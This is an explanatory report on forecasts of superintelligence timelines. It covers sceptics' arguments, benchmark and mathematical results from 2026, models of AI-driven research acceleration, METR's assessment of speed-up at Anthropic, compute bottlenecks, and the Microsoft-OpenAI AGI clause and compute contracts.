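Yann LeCun has called large language models, which learn mainly from text and underlie ChatGPT and Claude, a dead end for superintelligence because they lack an understanding of the physical world, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reported that he told an audience in April that these systems manipulate language well enough to fool people into thinking they are smart. He wants researchers to work on designs that can reason, understand the world and plan. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because he left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative.

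LeCun predicts that LLMs will fall short of human-level intelligence however large they become. Much of his evidence comes from the physical world. In mid-2026, French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reported his claim that LLMs are almost useless on real-world signals such as industrial video, which he thinks explains why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. An LLM-based robot that learned unfamiliar chores about as quickly as a child would be strong evidence against his prediction. So would an LLM that took over AI research, since research requires planning and judgement.

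Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, superintelligence may not be far away. A Superhuman AI Researcher does not need to drive or load a dishwasher. If LLMs become good enough at research, they could help find the design that LeCun is looking for. His argument implies a long delay only if AI research requires abilities that LLMs cannot acquire.

### Marcus's case against the benchmarks

Marcus objects to how people interpret test results. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a machine-written summary of his May 2026 essay, he considers METR's 50% success rate a low bar and weak evidence of reliable performance. He also points out that METR's tasks are mostly in software, and that some of the gains may come from connecting models to conventional programs rather than from making them larger.

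Reliability matters because the risk of failure compounds with each step of a project. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and nobody catches mistakes. An AI with a 50% chance of completing each step will finish about one project in a thousand. At 80% it will finish about one in nine, and at 99% about nine in ten.

But a stricter threshold delays the date only by the extra time AI needs to reach it. METR's 80% horizon has recently been growing at a similar pace to its 50% horizon. Marcus's objection implies a long delay only if progress stalls between 80% reliability and the level real jobs require, a range that METR's two published horizons do not cover.

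Evidence outside the benchmarks supports him better. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) noted in April that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The group says its research overturns the view, which METR's evidence had supported, that AI gains abilities in sudden surges, going from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

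Even so, scores on some benchmarks have risen quickly. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which people can solve every environment, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Astra reached 99.9% when it could use memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

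These results make it hard to argue that AI is close to a ceiling on such tests. They do not show whether the same ability carries over to work that nobody can score automatically, which is the main point for both Marcus and Naam.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Between September and November, AI also solved famous unsolved problems. Most of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check can still mislead if the code proves a slightly different statement from the one mathematicians care about, or doesn't match the written explanation.

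Independent experts have most thoroughly checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November in 17 million lines of Lean code. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two independent tools confirmed it proved exactly Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis. Several separate proof checkers also accepted it.

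A physics graduate student has claimed to have found a fatal flaw in the proof, and some AI sceptics have spread the claim. But Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that, according to experts, everything has held up. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) explains that the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not mean that the institute doubts the proof.

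OpenAI's results have had less scrutiny. On 26 October the company claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published. The proof covers only the first half of the official prize problem.

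In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code and the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. The Week's *Proof* describes complaints that OpenAI's system had drawn on unpublished work by Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI denies this. If the complaints are right, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do without human ideas.

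OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that many but not all of the proofs had Lean versions. On 26 October the company added claims about the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the speed of algorithms. It published the AI's output for both, but experts had only begun to work through it by the end of the month.

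The proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone shows that AI's mathematical ability arrived far earlier than most people expected. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers thought AI would not prove theorems worthy of the top journals until about 2045. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

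Zvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. That is plausible for tasks such as making code run faster, but less clear for choosing a research direction. Lean can check a proof without an experiment, while a company may need months and many chips to find out whether it chose a good direction.

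### How the sceptics replied

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not think it showed that AGI had arrived. He stressed that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and argued that AGI would not have needed him. Alpöge gives Claude more credit, saying that he steered it towards the right approach but that it "far outpaced" him near the end.

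The October results are harder to attribute to human guidance. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of them came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. The problems were less famous, however, and OpenAI tried about 4,000 of them to get 372 groups of results, or roughly nine groups per hundred problems. An AI with that success rate can be very useful in mathematics, where Lean can help weed out the failures, but it would be much less useful in a job where somebody had to find the mistakes by hand.

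Marcus (2026) made a version of this point at the time in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complaining that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method and failure rate to show whether the system was a step towards AGI or only a clever use of Lean. A comparable series of results in a field without automatic checking would be strong evidence against his view.

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk said the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since it still could not drive a car anywhere, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry passengers.

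LeCun is right that one proof does not amount to superintelligence. But his list of things AI cannot yet do is weak evidence for a distant date, because a few months earlier such a list could have included proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Doubts about the concept

Faster progress can refute the claim that superintelligence is far away, but not the claim that the word doesn't describe anything definite. LeCun's view is mostly of the first kind. Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* reports a talk in which he compared future AI to a staff of very smart people and said he did not feel threatened by working with people smarter than himself. He seems to think such machines are possible and that the industry is trying to build them the wrong way.

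Narayanan and Kapoor belong with the second group because they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Sinha (2026) does too, arguing in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the language people use about AI distorts their understanding of it and misdirects public concern. Neither objection depends on how many theorems AI proves. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills with no common scale, an AI could be much better than people at mathematics and much worse at running a shop, and there would be no good answer to the question of when it became superintelligent.

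Some responses to the Riemann proof raise a similar question about mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that AI's proofs so far have not done this. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians have good reason to want more than a computer check of the hypothesis, but the result of that check is the same whether or not anyone understands the argument. Likewise, an AI's improvements to AI systems would be real even if nobody understood how they worked.

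For the same reason, someone who rejects the concept of superintelligence can still forecast narrower milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, for example, depends on which researchers a company would choose, and a company could choose without anyone agreeing on what superintelligence means.

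## Whether AI-driven research speeds itself up

People who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 often agree about what AI can do today. Their disagreement is mostly about what will happen once AI does a large share of AI research. Progress may keep accelerating, or it may speed up for a while and then slow down.

### A simple model of the loop

Davidson and Daniel Eth reduced the question to one equation in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let I be the research input, meaning the labour that goes into improving the software. Then

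growth rate of S = c × I^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as much research labour makes progress twice as fast, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) does the same job as in the AI Futures Model. The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

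Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as much AI labour on those chips, so I grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

If λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling is assumed to take 12 months.

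| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14.5 years | Over 50 years |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 1.5 months | About 52 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5, software efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after about 58 months, so the equation must stop applying before then. r has to fall as software approaches its limits.

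Even if r is below 1, software could still improve very quickly for a year or two. With λ = 1, a tenfold increase in research effort, which is less than Davidson expects from AGI, would cut the first doubling from 12 months to 1.2 months. Even at r = 0.7, software would then double about five times in the first year, which is five years' progress at the old rate, before the slowdown had much effect. The size of the initial jump therefore matters as well as whether r exceeds 1.

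Researchers have tried to estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used this method and got a value a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. This range barely narrows down the date, since ten doublings in the example above would take about two and a half years at 3.6, a little over six years at 1.2, and about 18,000 years at 0.4.

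Another weakness of the historical estimates is that they come from years when companies were adding both researchers and chips. If some of the progress came from running more experiments on more chips, then r for labour alone, which is the input AI supplies, is lower than estimated.

A company could measure r more directly by giving AI agents a fixed set of chips, letting them improve a small model without human help, and recording how long each doubling of efficiency takes. If later doublings took less time than earlier ones, r would be above 1, at least at that scale.

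### What METR found at Anthropic

The investigation behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to observing the loop from outside. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, computing and staffing figures, code output, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

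METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's headline estimate of "around twice", which has a wider range, is a judgement based on everything its staff saw.

The estimate depends heavily on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump and that the trend had otherwise not changed. The internal models make this much harder to believe, but they provide only a few data points from a few months, and a large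 jump followed by ordinary growth can look like a steeper trend for a while. Scores from the models that Anthropic trains in the first half of 2027 should show whether this was a single jump or a steeper trend.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This could mean that Anthropic has sped up and its rivals have not, but if the rivals' figures leave out their best unreleased models, the comparison would understate their progress. Whichever companies are included, the index may exaggerate the improvement in real work because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

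METR had some independence from the company it was judging. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR had also criticised Anthropic before, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026).

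Cotra explains that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's rules has two parts. First, progress must have reached, or the company must expect it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

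METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance, but it does show that Anthropic's own data indicated nearly the same speed-up before METR's review, so METR's choice of method did not produce the result.

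The details are hard for outsiders to check. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and whether a conclusion depended on it, but not what it was. Even researchers at the two organisations, who could see the evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

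Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought explaining the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

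### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With some confidence, its staff ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. According to Rodriguez, other causes, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks such causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

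The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji to report how much faster the latest model let them work. By October they were reporting a speedup of about 12 times, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering and because a company does not progress 12 times as fast when each employee works 12 times as fast.

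METR had reached a similar view of such surveys in general. In a study of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) called surveys "flawed but useful" and said their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. When Anthropic published an earlier figure of 4 times, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

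Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests such numbers by asking what people would give up to keep their AI. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which a company whose researchers really work seven times as fast would sooner lose 98% of them than lose its AI. The arithmetic fits a rule that making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people (seven squared), since people working in parallel get in each other's way. By the same rule, a 12-fold speed-up would be worth more than 99% of the staff. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept anything like this trade.

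OpenAI asked its researchers two questions of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This leaves out any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided, and OpenAI's researchers may get less from AI than Anthropic's do. Still, two questions that imply the same speed-up are better evidence than emoji responses, and Anthropic could easily ask them too.

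Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used this figure to make another estimate, concluding that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers under every economic model he tried. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that colleagues disagreed. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. The gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found between coding activity and finished software is a reason to doubt this assumption.

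Lifland and colleagues derived their figure of 1.7 for AI's own contribution from METR's factor of 2 and its share of 80%. Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives nearly this number, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation shows how much uncertainty the single figure hides:

| Overall acceleration | AI causes 80% of it | AI causes 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
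| 2x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3x | 2.4x | 1.7x |

None of these numbers is an estimate of r. AI took over more and more of Anthropic's research during 2026, and that alone would speed up progress for a time whether r was above or below 1. To learn about r, METR would have to observe the growth rate once AI has little work left to take over, or distinguish the gains due to better AI from those due to wider use.

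### Whether chips for experiments hold research back

AI labour may not be able to speed up research much on its own, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments better, running smaller tests and making fewer mistakes. If σ is below 1, extra labour soon adds almost nothing.

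Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important and the supply of chips stays fixed. Research output then rises as follows:

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6x | 36x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could at most double output, so an intelligence explosion from software alone would be impossible, however good the AI's ideas were.

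Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got about 2.6 when the input was the total computing power available for research. The estimate fell to roughly zero when they instead counted how many experiments near the frontier each company could run, to account for useful experiments needing more computing power as the leading models grow.

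The same data therefore support either an explosion or a hard limit, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data are also sparse, covering only four companies over ten years. An AI company could get much better evidence by randomly giving some teams more chips and others more AI labour for a few months, then comparing what they achieved.

Anthropic's acceleration raises the same problem. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. He argues that Anthropic must have increased this faster than before, because more productive researchers can make better use of chips. In Greenblatt's model, raising computing power for experiments to twice its trend level makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in how much AI helps.

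Tadepalli concludes that experiment compute probably mattered about as much as AI's help, but his numbers do not quite support this. If overall progress doubled and experiment compute explains a factor of 1.24, a factor of about 1.6 remains. In the same model, AI would have to make researchers about seven times as fast to produce that factor, a figure he finds implausible. So either AI's help is very large, or something else contributed, or progress has not doubled.

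The numbers fit together much better if the true acceleration is 1.4, METR's estimate with all companies included. OpenAI's survey implies that AI's help makes overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying that by 1.24 for the extra experiments gives nearly 1.4. On this reading, AI's direct contribution would be about 1.1 instead of 1.7, and most of the case for a takeoff in 2027 would disappear. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which reading is right without knowing how much computing power it used for experiments each quarter. A chart of that, even without units, would be more useful than another staff survey.

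Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI helped cause the acceleration. But if each round of this feedback loop needs more chips, progress can speed up only as fast as the chip supply grows, and companies cannot expand that supply quickly, for the reasons *GATE* gives.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its staff were not confident about this, because their understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Two months earlier, in September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors had found that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. The two findings are compatible, because even if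 AI doubles the speed of research, progress would still slow down if companies stopped adding chips and people.

### Evidence from other companies

If AI is speeding up AI research in general, the effect should show up outside Anthropic. Naam cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, which seem to be evidence against a general speedup, and he reports similar findings from Google. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

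His evidence contradicts METR's less than it seems to. He asks how long a task AI can finish by itself, while METR found that AI at Anthropic helps mainly as an assistant. AI that can't be trusted to work alone for a day can still save a researcher hours. But forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher depend on AI taking over whole projects. If OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks is still growing slowly in mid-2027, those forecasts will be hard to defend.

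Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the trend to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26%, which seems unlikely, since people tend to delegate the easiest work first.

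In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to the news site Help Net Security, a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped thinking of Google DeepMind as a leading developer before its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models did extremely well on benchmarks in the autumn. Tadepalli notes that DeepMind's published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If a company can catch up with less help from AI, that help probably doesn't yet determine who leads. However, catching up is easier than leading, because a follower knows which results are possible and can often work out how its rivals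 got them. The evidence would be stronger if DeepMind stayed level with the leaders for a year.

Independent tests of AI agents on whole research projects are rare. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

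Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and both companies have released better models since. Still, the agents could build what each project required but failed to produce research that the specialists would accept, which suggests that coding was not the obstacle. P-Zero's results for Claude Opus 5 do not settle the matter, because they cover only tasks with checkable answers. A better test would repeat the two case studies with each new model, using twenty or thirty unpublished questions and judges who don't know which papers AI wrote. This would show whether taste is improving on work without checkable answers.

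In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues looked at publicly available models and concluded that the skills relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The most informative tests would now be ones that take people weeks, and those are expensive to set up.

### From AI research to everything else

Even if AI takes over AI research and the research then speeds itself up, the result would not yet be superintelligence, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is good at only one field. Tadepalli thinks people with early and late dates disagree mainly about the step from there to superintelligence. Many of those who expect a long wait say that AI will need data from outside AI research to become better than the best lawyers, surgeons or generals, and that a company cannot produce such data through more reasoning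 alone. METR's investigation covered only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds the objection generally plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

Data also arrive slowly in some fields. An AI research company can test an idea on a small model overnight, but a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to continue until some of the patients have had one. Ten thousand AI researchers could design better trials and waste fewer of them, but if a trial needed five years of follow-up, they would still have to wait five years.

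People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that the need for data is itself a research problem. A junior doctor learns medicine from far less text than a language model is trained on, so much more efficient ways of learning must exist, and a Superhuman AI Researcher's job would be to find them. It would also have a head start in each field, because current models have already been trained on most of what lawyers and doctors have published. And the AI that hospitals and law firms are using will collect new data as it works.

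The reply is strongest for fields where the knowledge is already written down and skill consists mostly of reasoning well about it, and weaker where experts learn from outcomes that nobody records or that take years to appear. Lifland and colleagues seem to allow for some of this, since they give TED-AI a lower probability of arriving by the end of 2027 than a Superhuman AI Researcher. They also define ASI as more capable than TED-AI, which Tadepalli treats as superintelligence.

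A small forecasting exercise from August 2025 found the same split. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it. The survey asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier rate of progress. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

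The forecasters then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Assuming success on this hard test therefore removed most of the disagreement about acceleration. Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have given them little new information, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027. Month-long projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues are therefore a better test than shorter ones.

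Although the experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration, they expected different effects. The institute also asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to keep the effects small.

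METR calls these results only suggestive, because only 18 people took part and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. If METR's estimate is right, the acceleration at Anthropic is still below the threefold rate the forecasters considered.

An AI company could test the claim about outside data well before any takeoff. It could choose a profession for which it has bought no training data and has no automatic tests, and ask experienced members of that profession to compare each new model's work with their colleagues'. If the models improve there about as fast as they improve at AI research, better AI researchers probably do produce models that are better at everything. If the models' work in that profession lags further behind with each release, the time from automated research to superintelligence will depend on how fast companies can gather data in one field after another.

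## Commercial partnerships and state programmes that could bring the date forward

If AI research needs chips as well as ideas, a deal that gets more chips to an AI company sooner could bring superintelligence forward. Deals can also speed up progress by paying for data centres and power plants, by giving one company access to another's models and research methods, or by rewarding a company for reaching a milestone. Some terms can slow progress, for example by preventing a partner from building its own AI. Terms that only specify who may announce a milestone don't make any model more capable.

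The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has had terms of all these kinds.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which was open to dispute. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement added a financial test. Under that reported test, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

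That is an odd test of capability. A cheap and popular product could pass it without outperforming people at most work, and an AI that took over AI research might fail it if OpenAI kept the system in-house.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, which might have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

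The clause could still have indirectly affected when anyone built AGI. An investor who may lose access to a technology as soon as it succeeds has less reason to pay for it. But Microsoft invested more than $13 billion, so the effect was probably small.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025. Some concern the declaration of AGI and others concern the work of building it:

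| Term from October 2025 | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI | Declaration |
| The revenue-sharing agreement lasts until the panel verifies AGI | Declaration |
| Microsoft keeps rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI | Declaration, by lowering the stakes |
| Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's research methods through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that comes first | Both |
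| Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners | Building |
| OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal to supply computing power | Building |

The last term probably matters most for timing, because it let OpenAI buy computing power from whoever could deliver it first.

The effect of Microsoft's new freedom is harder to judge. Another rich company trying to build AGI adds money and competition, but it also spreads scarce chips and researchers more thinly. In 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, the company trained its first reasoning model from scratch, without using anyone else's models, and it was unclear whether that model could catch up with the leading models.

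If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would also be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but gave no number. Such limits can quickly become restrictive. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a limit ten times the largest run in October 2025 would be smaller than the largest runs by the spring of 2027.

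In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced another amendment to its agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

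The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer affects the revenue share. The announcement did not mention the expert panel or OpenAI's research methods, so Microsoft's access to those methods might still end early if the panel verified AGI before 2030. Apart from that, OpenAI now has little contractual reason to declare AGI early or late.

### The largest compute contracts

*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investor newsletter AIStockWire, counted $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing power by mid-November 2026. The total includes upper limits that the buyers may never reach. The largest contract is OpenAI's with Oracle. Anthropic's contracts are much better documented, because the company had to describe them before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to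 R&D* (2026) lists their terms.

| Contract | Size | Delivery | Can the buyer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Oracle | About $300 billion | At least one campus is running a year late | Terms not public |
| Anthropic with Broadcom, for Google-designed chips | About $161 billion in rent over five-year leases | Some in 2026, more from 2027 | No, except on default |
| Anthropic with SpaceXAI, for Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Full capacity by December 2026 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

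The delayed campus is Project Jupiter in New Mexico. Reuters' *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* cites a person familiar with the deal, who blamed the delay on trouble getting power to the site. On 20 November Oracle said it had secured all the funding for its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). That removes one risk, but funding alone does not guarantee a grid connection.

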